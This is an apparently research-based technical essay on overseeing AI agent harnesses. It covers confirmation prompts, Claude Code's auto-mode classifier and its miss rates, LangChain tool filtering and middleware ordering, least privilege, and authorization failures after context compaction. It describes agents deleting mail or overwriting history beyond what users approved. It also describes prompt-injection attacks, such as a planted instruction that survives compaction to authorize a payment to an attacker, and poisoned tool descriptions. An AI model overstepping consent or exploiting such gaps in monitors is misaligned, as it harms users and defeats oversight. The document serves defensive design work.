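Sandboxes limit harm without asking anyone for approval, but they can suit the work poorly. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate tasks or left valuable files exposed inside it. Users turn off a sandbox that often gets in the way. A sandbox also cannot prevent harm done through access that the task requires. The mail assistant has to reach the mail server, so a sandbox that allows this also allows it to send an unwanted message.

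### What a good prompt contains

Hossain and colleagues derive four rules for the prompts that remain. The prompt should repeat the user's own restriction word for word, show the exact action from the harness's records, describe its combined effect, and let the reviewer check each claim. Salerno and colleagues would add whether the user can undo it. A request from the mail assistant might then contain the following:

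- **Your instruction:** "Do not delete or send anything until I confirm."
- **Action:** move 212 messages from 31 senders to the bin.
- **Unusual items:** three of the messages come from people you have written to.
- **Undo:** you can restore them for 30 days.
- **Choices:** approve all, leave out the three, open the list, or refuse.

The third line matters most because it directs a reader with ten seconds to spare to the messages most likely to be mistakes. It also makes the user depend on the harness to recognise important senders. If the harness misses one, the short list will wrongly reassure the user. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to an incorrect summary, and they say this needs to be studied next.

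Mitchell and colleagues want some prompts to be harder to answer. The assistant could ask the user which senders to keep before showing its own list, so that the list doesn't influence the user's opinion. Users tend to dislike interfaces that demand this effort, so it makes more sense to ask before emptying a mailbox than before deleting each newsletter.

### Classifiers in place of prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic introduced the mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

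According to Anthropic, an action can take one of three routes. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions the user has allowed by a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, biased towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case at length and makes the final decision. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it, but the classifier also lacks context. In the mail example, such a classifier would see the message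 IDs in the `delete_mail` call but not the search results that identify the messages as newsletters.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
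| - | - | - | - |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

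The classifier did far better than people in Anthropic's August experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have blocked 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a classifier is better suited to those than to borderline questions of consent.

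Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. In a test with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test of planted instructions, no attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same Claude models without it, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

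Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from other companies, so the results may differ for the product Anthropic ships. A more cautious reviewer reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. Any reviewer, human or machine, that judges a command by its text faces this problem, because the text is the same in both versions.

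The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a model a short report of what changed and keeps the result only if the model approves. This cut harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe counterparts. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so it can preview a deletion but not a sent message, which can't be taken back. The tests did not include an attacker whose tool behaves well until it is outside the copy.

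Hossain and colleagues used a gate to stop the kind of violation in their invoice example. Its code tracked which data each file came from and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it could not assess. With no human decision, the gate reduced unsafe effects in 120 attacks from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. When some of the agent's activity was missing from the records, the gate blocked so many actions that only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

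### Whether to keep the person

These results favour automatic review for obvious dangers, but the user is still needed. The classifier's typical mistake is about what the user agreed to, which the user knows best. For example, a general model of risk can't predict that the mail user wants to keep a dull newsletter because a friend writes it. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high, and its August announcement still recommends such review for changes to critical production systems.

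Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better models will make oversight unnecessary, because different users want different things from the same system. They would instead redesign the reviewer's job, with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the agent, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving quickly. An organisation that pays people to review can do this, but a person using an agent to clear out their own inbox has no one to rotate with.

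The case against frequent prompts is that they provide false assurance. People in Yan's study reported high control under all three designs, although some blocked considerably more overreach than others. A company may likewise treat a log full of approvals as evidence that someone checked each action. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. They have not observed this happening.

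A weak check is still better than none if everything else stays the same. The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command would have prevented real damage. Confirmation prompts do harm when a developer relies on them instead of a stronger limit, or when users get so tired of them that they turn on YOLO mode. On current evidence, a mail assistant should use prompts for the few decisions that only the user can make, and should not rely on them to prevent a disaster.

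A developer can test how much the prompts help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. The mail assistant could occasionally propose deleting an obviously valuable message, with the harness set never to delete it. Users should know in advance that such tests occur. An employer could also misuse the results to monitor staff. If most users approve the planted deletion, the developer should show fewer prompts and rely more on the bin and on limits that work when nobody is paying attention.

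## Filtering tools and changing instructions at each step

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the user's attention can leave the `delete_mail` tool off the list sent to the model. Middleware can shorten this list and rewrite the system prompt before every model call. Both changes affect only the model's input, so neither is enough to prevent a deletion.

### Rewriting the request

In LangChain, middleware makes these changes in `wrap_model_call`. Suppose the mail developer wants to hide `delete_mail` until the user has confirmed a list of messages.

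1. The harness assembles a request with the system prompt, the history and all four tools.
2. The middleware reads the agent's state and finds no confirmation.
3. It calls `request.override(tools=...)` with a list of the other three tools.
4. It passes the changed request to the handler, which calls the model.
5. At the next step, the harness starts again from the full list, and the middleware has to shorten it again.

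`request.override(system_message=...)` replaces the system prompt in the same way. LangChain's developer guide *Agents* also describes a shortcut called `dynamic_prompt`, for which the developer writes a function that takes the request and returns the prompt text. In one example, the prompt asks for technical detail for experts and simple explanations for beginners. The mail developer could use the same method to add "Ask before deleting" during a clean-up.

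### Letting a model choose the tools

With dozens of tools, it is hard to write a rule for when each one is relevant. LangChain's `LLMToolSelectorMiddleware` uses a second model, the selector, to choose tools. Before each call to the main model, the selector receives the tools' names and descriptions and an instruction to pick "the most relevant", according to Supermodel Tools' *tool_selection.py*.

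LangChain's *LLMToolSelectorMiddleware* describes a `max_tools` setting that limits how many tools the main model receives, with no limit by default. If the selector picks too many, the middleware keeps only the first ones, up to the limit. `always_include` names tools that the main model always receives, and these do not count towards the limit. If the selector's answer is malformed, the middleware tries once more. If that also fails, it raises an error, unless the developer has set it to fall back on no tools, all tools or a fixed list.

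The selector has little information about the task, because the only part of the conversation it receives in the code shown in Supermodel Tools' *wrap_model_call()* is the user's last message. If the mail user began with "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later writes "carry on with the older ones", the selector receives only the second message. That message stays the same until the user writes again, so the selector repeats the same selection task before every step. For this reason, LangChain noted when it added the layer that storing the result might make sense.

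The main model can also look for tools itself. *Dynamic Tool Loading*, from the documentation for Swarms, another agent framework, describes a `tool_search` tool that finds other tools by keyword and makes them available on the next turn. Each search adds an extra step. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar searches on their own servers, and LangChain has middleware that uses these server-side searches.

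### Accuracy and cost

Long lists of tools take up context and make mistakes more likely. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) mentions a setup whose 58 tool descriptions took about 55,000 tokens. In tests reported in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. Replacing a list of 372 tools with a shortlist of 15 cut token use from about 506,000 to 21,000.

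The benefit depends on how the system draws up the shortlist. The usual method compares the conversation with each tool's description. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead used records of successful runs. Their system finds past runs that began with the same calls in the current turn and scores each tool *t* that came next:

*s*(*t*) = [(1 − *w*) × *L*(*t*) + *w* × *P*(*t*)] / *T*

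*P*(*t*) is the logarithm of how often tool *t* came next. *L*(*t*), also a logarithm, measures how closely the current conversation resembles those in which agents chose *t*. A small trained model sets the weight *w* and the scale *T* at each step. The main model receives the tools with the highest scores. If the sequence of calls is new, or the scores are nearly equal, the system uses the tools' descriptions instead.

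GPT-5.4 chose correctly 57.2% of the time from a full list of 128 retail and telecom tools and 61.9% of the time from a shortlist of five, which used 80% fewer input tokens. In this test, the researchers replaced each wrong call with the right one before the next step. When the agent had to continue from its own mistakes, it completed 58.2% of tasks with the full list and 58.3% with the shortlist, which used 61% fewer input tokens per step. The evidence that shortlists save tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help agents complete more tasks.

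Shortlists based on descriptions often did worse than the full list. The table gives the share of correct choices in three of the tests.

| Test and model | Tools on shortlist | Full list | Shortlist from descriptions | Shortlist from past runs |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| API-Bank, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 82.4% | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| BFCL v3, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 61.1% | 59.0% | 68.1% |
| Retail and telecom (smallest version), Grok 4.20 | 10 | 62.4% | 35.8% | 70.8% |

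Filtering out a needed tool is worse than keeping an unneeded one, because the main model can ignore an extra tool but can't easily use one it wasn't given. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a search over 121 tools ranked the right one first 92.1% of the time, so an agent that received only the top result would lack the right tool in about one case in 13. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but brings back the problem that filtering is meant to solve. According to *The 99% Success Paradox*, a list of 100 candidates almost always includes a suitable tool, but the model's accuracy is 10 to 16 percentage points lower than with ten candidates, and the tokens cost ten times as much.

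These systems rank tools by similarity or past use, while LangChain's selector uses a language model to choose them, so its error rate could be quite different. Developers would need to measure it on their own tools.

### Selecting, hiding and refusing

Middleware can leave a tool out of the list it gives the model because the task doesn't need it or because the user isn't allowed to use it. It can also refuse the model's call to a tool. Developers often confuse these three controls.

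| Control | What the code decides | What happens if the model calls the tool anyway |
| - | - | - |
| Selecting for relevance | Whether this step needs the tool | The tool can still run |
| Hiding for lack of permission | Whether this user may use the tool | The tool can still run |
| Refusing at execution | Whether this call may run with these arguments | The tool does not run |

LangChain illustrates the second control with a filter for three kinds of user. Administrators get all the tools, editors get everything except `delete_data`, and viewers get only tools whose names begin with `read_`. According to a comment in the code, editors can't delete, but the filter only removes `delete_data` from the list of tools sent to the model.

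A tool missing from that list can still run, because LangGraph keeps a separate list for execution. According to *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, LangGraph matches tool names to functions once, when the developer creates the agent, so filtering a request later doesn't change that record. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that LangGraph runs whichever tool matches the name in the model's call and, by default, doesn't check whether the call is authorised. Swarms, under the heading "Deferred is not disabled", warns developers that its own framework behaves the same way.

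The mail assistant could run into this problem as follows.

1. The user confirms a list of 212 newsletters, and the assistant calls `delete_mail`. The call stays in the history.
2. The confirmation has now served its purpose, so the middleware hides `delete_mail` again.
3. The user asks the assistant to look at newsletters from the year before.
4. The model imitates the earlier call and writes a new one, with 180 other message IDs.
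5. LangGraph finds `delete_mail` in its record and deletes the messages.

If the middleware refused the call in `wrap_tool_call`, the newsletters would not be deleted at the fifth step. An approval gate that listed `delete_mail` would also prevent their deletion unless someone approved the call.

Hiding also applies only to whole tools. Suppose the assistant has another tool, `update_mail`, that can add a label to a message or move it to any folder, including the bin. If the developer hides only `delete_mail`, the assistant can still delete mail with `update_mail`, but hiding both would stop it from adding labels. Code that runs at the tool call can read the arguments and refuse only a move to the bin. The developer still has to identify every tool that can delete mail, but can keep their harmless uses.

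Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* describes a similar limit in its agent framework. In one example, the agent starts with a tool for fetching a record, and using it makes a second tool available for updating records. This ensures that the model fetches a record first, but it could then update a different one. Microsoft therefore adds middleware that compares the two record numbers and returns an error if they differ. It also warns that removing a tool takes effect only at the next step, so calls the model has already made in the same response still run.

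LangChain's *Dynamic tool calling in LangGraph agents* promotes changing tool lists to "enforce workflows", such as requiring a login before sensitive actions. Changing the list makes the agent more likely to follow the intended order, but it enforces that order only if the harness also rejects calls that come too early.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent with a smaller tool list may only appear to follow this principle, because its harness may still be able to run every tool with any arguments.

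Mellafe Zuvic examined the code of LangChain and LangGraph, of LlamaIndex (another agent framework), and of Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them let the developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. An attacker who plants text in something the agent reads could therefore get the agent to misuse access that the attacker lacks. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy".

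To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to redirect a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service, but a checking layer called ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on its list, restricted arguments such as account numbers have approved values, any amount is below a ceiling, and actions that need protection against duplicates carry a unique key. It also refuses the call if the check itself fails.

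ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. The system's designer ran these small tests, and the results depend on the policy being correct. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the check for amounts above the ceiling failed to catch.

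The policy must not come from a model's output, even indirectly. If a model could add an account to the approved list, the planted text that caused the harmful call could also make the model permit it. The same applies to LangChain's tool selector, so its choices should not count as permissions.

### Learning permissions from users

A person could write such a policy in advance, but a personal agent constantly needs new kinds of data for new tasks. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could predict what users would permit. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, choosing "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". Five questions included data that the tool didn't need, and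 all 20 carried a warning that this might happen.

Participants shared too much far more often than too little. Only 3% never shared unnecessary data, and no one made the right choice for every item. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had recognised it as unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive items, and withheld a social security number in 46% of the cases where it was necessary.

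The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model, given examples of a user's earlier decisions, with data on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy reached 94.4% on decisions where it was highly confident, but this left others undecided. With no history for a user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four requests improved this by 10.8%.

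An agent that used these predictions would ask far fewer questions, but about one decision in seven would differ from the user's own. Even perfect predictions would not guarantee least privilege, because they would reproduce the user's habit of sharing too much. The participants also made choices about imaginary tasks, with none of their own data at stake. The mail assistant would be safer if code excluded data that a tool doesn't need and the predictor handled only the rest. The harness would still have to apply each decision, which the study left to other work.

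### When the selector drops a safeguard

Suppose the mail developer adds two tools, `ask_user` and `check_legal_hold`, and sets `max_tools` to 3. The user writes "clear out last year's newsletters". The selector is likely to pick `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `delete_mail`, because they are the most relevant to that request. The assistant could then still ask a question in an ordinary reply, but it could not check for a legal hold.

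Ranking tools by past use helps if agents made a required check in most successful runs. Kher and colleagues report that their system made agents follow required procedures more closely. But if only one request in a thousand concerns a legal hold, the tool that checks for holds will rank low.

The simplest remedy is a fixed list of tools that are never filtered out. A developer building a mail agent can put both safeguards in `always_include`, and Swarms likewise never hides the tools with which its agent plans, finishes a task or responds to the user. This reduces accuracy only slightly, or even improves it. Kher and colleagues tested adding three widely used tools to every shortlist. With GPT-5.4 and five ranked tools, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.6% in a banking test but fell from 61.9% to 59.9% in the test with 128 retail and telecom tools. However, they chose the three tools by how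 widely agents used them, which would leave out a rarely used safeguard, so the developer has to add it by name.

Including a tool on the list doesn't ensure that the model calls it. Microsoft lets the developer force the model to call a named tool first, which would guarantee one call to `check_legal_hold`, but the model could still check the wrong messages or fail to act on the result. Protecting a message under legal hold requires code that blocks its deletion.

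Choosing tools by relevance can also show the model a dangerous tool too early. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *ToolChoiceConfusion* that tools for searching, drafting and sending are all relevant to "find an email and draft a reply", but only the search is useful before the agent has found the message. In their method, the developer records what each tool requires and produces. Code then searches for the shortest sequence of tools to the goal and shows the model only the next one. In tests with 102 tasks and 100 tools, this used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool, and agents succeeded as often as with the best alternative method that used the same records. The tasks were artificial, with simulated results and known correct sequences, so the records were more reliable than they would be in most real systems.

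The shortest sequence of tools can also leave out a safeguard. `search_mail` produces message IDs, and `delete_mail` requires them, so the shortest way to delete newsletters is to search and then delete, and the method would never show the model `ask_user`. If the developer specifies that `delete_mail` also requires a confirmation, and that only `ask_user` can produce one, the sequence becomes search, ask, delete. However, the published method treats a tool's products as available once the tool has run, so asking the question would count as confirmation even if the user said no. The harness should instead record a confirmation only when the user agrees.

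### Prompts and tool lists that change between steps

An agent whose requests vary is harder to test. With three kinds of user and four phases of work, the middleware could produce 12 different system prompts. A selector that picks three tools out of ten can produce 120 different lists, which makes 1,440 combinations before counting anything the user writes. Tests may miss the combination in which a viewer starts a clean-up without the tool for checking legal holds.

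A rule can also disappear between two steps. Suppose the middleware adds "ask before deleting" to the prompt whenever the latest message contains the word "delete". The rule is there when the user asks for deletions, but one step later the latest message is a list of search results and the rule is gone. In Microsoft's framework, a removed tool can reappear because the tool list resets at the start of each run. If a function removes `delete_mail` because the user has said "stop deleting", the tool comes back when the user sends the next message. In both cases, it is safer to store the rule in the agent's saved state and apply it at every step until the user changes it. Standing rules should keep the same wording throughout, and only less important instructions should vary.

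Missing information can have the same effect. LangChain's filter for three kinds of user treats someone with no recorded role as a viewer, the most restricted kind. A second example on the same page reads each user's permitted tools from storage, but gives the model every tool if it finds no entry for the user. A developer who copied that example to enforce permissions would give a new user more access than an existing one.

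To find such faults, the developer needs a record of each request after all the changes, as with context editing. A logging layer between the selector and the model can save the system prompt and the tool names the model receives. One of LangChain's own tests, indexed by Supermodel Tools, checks the selector this way. The log should also record the user's role and the phase of work, to help explain why a tool or rule was missing. If the provider runs the tool search on its own servers, the log should also include the provider's response.

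Changing the tool list also costs money because it breaks the prompt cache. Swarms reduces this cost by keeping tools in a stable order and telling the model to load everything it expects to need in one search. Fewer changes also mean fewer combinations to test.

### Outside text in the selector's input

LangChain's selector doesn't receive the e-mails that the assistant opens, which protects it from instructions planted there. But if a user pastes an e-mail into the chat, the selector's input includes the sender's text as part of the last message. Tool descriptions can also contain planted instructions, because outside companies write many of them. The selector receives these descriptions as part of the required format for its answer, and according to LangChain, model providers often add this format to the system prompt. A description such as "always choose this tool for mail" could therefore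 reach the selector alongside its own instructions.

Keyword search has a similar weakness. Swarms gives a tool three points for each search term that matches its name and one point for a match in its description or argument names. An outside company could fill a description with common words to make its tool appear more often.

A developer can limit the damage a misled selector can do by having code remove forbidden tools before the selector chooses. This code should take the user's identity from the signed-in session and the phase of work from events the harness has recorded, not from text in the conversation. The selector could then still pick an unhelpful tool, but it could not offer the model one that the user isn't allowed to use. The same check has to run again when the model calls a tool, because the model can still name a hidden one.

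If a user should never have a tool, the developer can create that user's agent without it, so LangGraph has no function to run. A LangChain forum user complains in *Allow graceful handling of "Tool not found" errors in LangGraph ToolNode* that a call to a nonexistent tool stopped the whole run before any middleware could respond. For a mail assistant that should only read, a stopped run does less harm than a deleted message. This approach doesn't suit the user who wants to confirm deletions first, because the assistant needs `delete_mail` as soon as the user agrees.

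## Combining the layers: order, interaction and stopping

An assistant that may delete mail only if its user agrees needs one layer to shorten the history, another to keep the user's rule in the context, a third to hold deletions for approval and a fourth to record what happened. Layers that each work correctly alone can still fail together, sometimes only because the developer listed them in the wrong order.

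### Ordering rules

LangChain runs the layers in an order that depends on the type of hook:

- "Before" hooks run from the first layer in the developer's list to the last.
- "After" hooks run in reverse, from the last layer to the first.
- "Wrap" hooks nest. The first layer is outermost, so it handles the request first and the response last.

Suppose the mail developer installs three layers. A register uses `before_model` to look for standing rules and `wrap_model_call` to add them to the request. A summariser uses `before_model` to replace the whole history with a summary. A logger uses `wrap_model_call` to save each request. The user then states a rule in the message that pushes the history past the summariser's trigger, and the summary omits the rule.

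| Stage | Register, summariser, logger | Logger, summariser, register |
| - | - | - |
| `before_model`, first | The register stores the rule | The summariser replaces the history |
| `before_model`, second | The summariser replaces the history | The register finds no rule to store |
| `wrap_model_call`, outer layer | The register adds the rule to the request | The logger saves the request |
| `wrap_model_call`, inner layer | The logger saves the request with the rule | The register has nothing to add |
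| Model call | The model receives the rule | The model never receives the rule |

The second order can also make the log misleading. If the register had stored the rule an hour earlier, it would add the rule to the request only after the logger had saved its copy, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the model never received the rule. LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first, which suits the register but not a logger that has to capture the final request.

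"After" hooks run in the reverse of the order in which the developer lists them, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one `after_model` layer replaces a mailing list's name with its 12 addresses, and an approval gate in the same hook shows the call to the user. The developer has to put the gate before the other layer so that it runs second. Otherwise the user approves a call containing the mailing list's name, and the other layer then replaces the name with the addresses.

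Order also affects what the layers save. If two `wrap_model_call` layers write different values to the same ordinary state field, LangChain keeps the outer layer's value. For example, if an inner layer records "not confirmed" and an outer one records "confirmed", the field would be saved as "confirmed". If an outer layer retries a model call, LangChain discards the state updates from the earlier attempts, so a log that needs to include failed attempts should be stored outside the agent's state.

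### Approval, retries and errors

In per-call review, the gate pauses inside the tool call, where the retry and error-handling layers also run. LangChain tells developers to list the gate before these layers so that it wraps them. A message to Anna then goes out as follows.

1. The gate pauses, and the user approves the message.
2. The retry layer calls `send_mail`, but the mail server times out.
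3. The retry layer calls `send_mail` again, and the message goes out.

If the retry layer were outside the confirmation gate, a second attempt would pass through the gate again, and the user would have to approve the same message twice. An invalid answer from the user would also look like a failed tool call. The retry layer would repeat the call, or an error-handling layer would send the problem to the model, although only the user can correct the answer.

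A drawback of the recommended order is that one approval covers several attempts. If the first message reached the server but the server's reply was lost, the retry sends Anna a second copy. The developer can exclude `send_mail` from retries, or give each message a unique key so that the server ignores duplicates.

Layers outside the gate run again when the user answers, so they must have no side effects before they call their handlers. In an example from LangChain's *Interrupts*, code that creates an audit record before a pause creates another each time the run resumes. The mail assistant's log would show one proposed deletion twice, unless the developer uses the tool call's ID as the record's key so that the second write replaces the first. If the assistant runs inside a larger agent, that agent's code before the pause can also run again.

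A custom gate that asks two questions in one block of code can also apply an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. Suppose the gate asks "Delete these 212 newsletters?", with "Empty the bin too?" to follow, and the user answers yes. If a condition has changed by the time the run resumes and the code skips the first question, LangGraph uses that yes as the answer to the second.

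### When a summary becomes a permission

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses the term "compositional safety failures" for cases where components pass their own tests but behave unsafely together. It notes that research on agents has mostly examined one component at a time.

The mail assistant could fail this way even after a valid approval. Suppose the user confirms the deletion of ten messages, and a later summary records this as "the user approved deleting old newsletters". The model then calls `delete_mail` for 200 more. A gate that lists `delete_mail` by name would still pause, but one that infers permissions from the user's words may not, because the harness may have replaced those words with the summary. This example is a deduction from how the layers work, but researchers have documented a close counterpart.

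Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied Progent, a system in which a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, which code then enforces. The model takes the request from the latest user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. One of their banking examples shows the consequence:

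1. The user asks how much they spent in March.
2. The agent reads a transaction that contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker.
3. Progent blocks the payment, because the user's question does not call for one.
4. The harness compacts the history, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work.
5. At the next request, Progent derives a new policy from the summary. It permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

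In 30 banking runs where the summary was a user message, the attacker's account appeared in the new policy 16 times. It appeared in none of the 28 runs where the same kind of summary was a tool result. In a test of 100 task-attack pairs, the attack succeeded after compaction in 31 with Progent and 33 with no defence.

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries in these tests. The researchers also had Progent write a new policy for each request, whereas its own integrations write one per session. A single policy per session would avoid the problem, but the agent then finished the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

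Stronger summarisers usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay the rent to a stated account, and a false notice gave a different account. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the false account, but policies based on a strong model's summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

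Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that it allows an account from a genuine record, and *p*ₐ the probability that it allows one from a forged record. Then

*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ)

Here *P*ₗ and *P*ₐ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell them apart. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates a genuine record perfectly, the system must allow the forgery as often as the genuine record, however good the summarisation prompt is.

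The remedy is to give the agent the summary and the authoriser only the user's own messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and copies the messages unchanged through every compaction. It checks that no message is forged, missing or out of order, so nobody can restore an old permission by dropping the user's later "cancel that". If a check fails, the authoriser permits nothing. No attacker action succeeded in 40 runs under attack with this design.

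For the mail assistant, keeping the user's exact words might still not be enough. "Yes, delete those ten" does not identify the ten messages, because the list was in the assistant's reply. The harness should save each approval with the message IDs it covers.

### Lost rejections, missing details and unanswered questions

Three more interactions follow from the mechanisms, although no source here measured how often they occur in a complete stack.

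When a person rejects a tool call, the confirmation gate puts the rejection where the tool's result would go, so context editing can later clear it as an old tool result. The context then contains a call to `delete_mail` followed by a placeholder, just as it would if the deletion had gone ahead. A summary can lose the rejection too, since Salle and colleagues found that exclusions such as "don't touch X" were among the constraints summaries dropped most often.

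If the assistant proposes the same deletion again, the gate pauses again. This protects the mail for the moment, but the user has to keep refusing the same request and may eventually approve it out of fatigue. Where a model decides on permissions, noting a refusal in the summary is not enough. In tests by Fei and colleagues, when a summary described the attacker's account in words such as "declined" or "blocked" but did not call it suspicious, the new policy still named that account in 42% of cases. The harness could instead save the rejected message IDs and have code refuse any later call that includes them, unless the user lifts the block.

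Clearing can also deprive the reviewer of information. Suppose a `delete_mail` call contains 212 message IDs, which mean nothing to the reviewer. Context editing may have removed the senders and subjects from the text the model last received, and if a summariser has overwritten the stored history, they are gone from there too. The model can't reliably supply them, because it has lost the same results. The application should therefore get these details from the mail server when it builds the approval request.

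A tool filter can interfere with a pinned rule, for example by removing `ask_user` when the rule requires the assistant to ask first. The assistant can still ask in an ordinary reply, but that ends the run. If the harness automatically sends "continue" whenever a run ends, the model receives that word as the answer to its question. Keeping `ask_user` available helps, and the harness should also label automatic messages so that neither the model nor a later layer mistakes them for the user's consent.

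### One session under two configurations

A text rule and a full stack differ most clearly over a long session. In this hypothetical example, the same model and summariser clear out the same mailbox under two configurations. The first has the confirmation rule only in the conversation. The second pins the rule, gates `delete_mail` and `send_mail`, and writes a full log outside the history.

| Time and event | Rule only in the conversation | Pinned rule, gate and log |
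| - | - | - |
| 9:00, the user asks for a clean-up and adds "don't delete or send anything until I confirm" | The rule is in the first message | The harness also stores the rule outside the history |
| 9:40, compaction | The summary gives the task as "delete old newsletters" and omits the rule | The summary is the same, but the harness adds the rule after it and the log keeps the original messages |
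| 9:41, the user types "continue" | The model calls `delete_mail` for 50 messages, and the harness deletes them | The model makes the same call despite the rule, and the gate pauses |
| 9:43, the user types "stop" | The message waits while the harness deletes more mail | The run is already paused, and nothing is gone |
| 9:50, the user investigates | The saved history contains the summary but not the rule | The log shows the rule, the summary, the proposed call and the lack of an approval |

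The first configuration would often get through such a session without harm, as most sessions did in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. A developer who tries the assistant a few times may therefore see nothing wrong. Repeating the rule did not prevent every unauthorised deletion in that experiment, so the second configuration needs the gate as well as the pinned rule.

"Continue" could mean "keep looking" or "go ahead and delete". In the first configuration, the harness acts on whichever meaning the model picks. In the second, the word has no effect on the gate, because the gate accepts decisions only through its button.

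The second configuration can still fail after 9:43. In per-call review, an unanswered request stays pending, and its tool runs as soon as someone approves it. If "stop" ends the conversation but leaves the request open, the user might approve it the next morning while clearing notifications, so a stop command also has to cancel pending approvals.

### Stopping without the model

A stop message sent to the model can fail even if the model would obey it, because the message may arrive too late. LangChain's *Double texting* describes four ways in which its hosted service can handle a message sent during a run:

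| Policy | What happens to "stop" |
| - | - |
| Reject | The service refuses the new message and the run continues |
| Enqueue | The message waits until the run has finished |
| Interrupt | The run halts, keeps its progress and then processes the message |
| Rollback | The run halts, and the service discards its progress before processing the message |

LangChain's default is enqueue, so the model would receive "stop" only after the clean-up had finished. Interrupt is better, but it can leave a tool call unfinished, and the harness must then check whether the call took effect. Rollback reverts only the agent's state, so the deleted messages stay deleted and the agent no longer has a record of deleting them.

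OpenClaw delivers an ordinary message sooner. By default, it inserts the message after the current tool calls finish and before the next model call, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. This does not halt a tool already running. One command in the inbox incident carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", according to the screenshot that Willison describes. A message delivered between tool calls would wait for such a loop to end.

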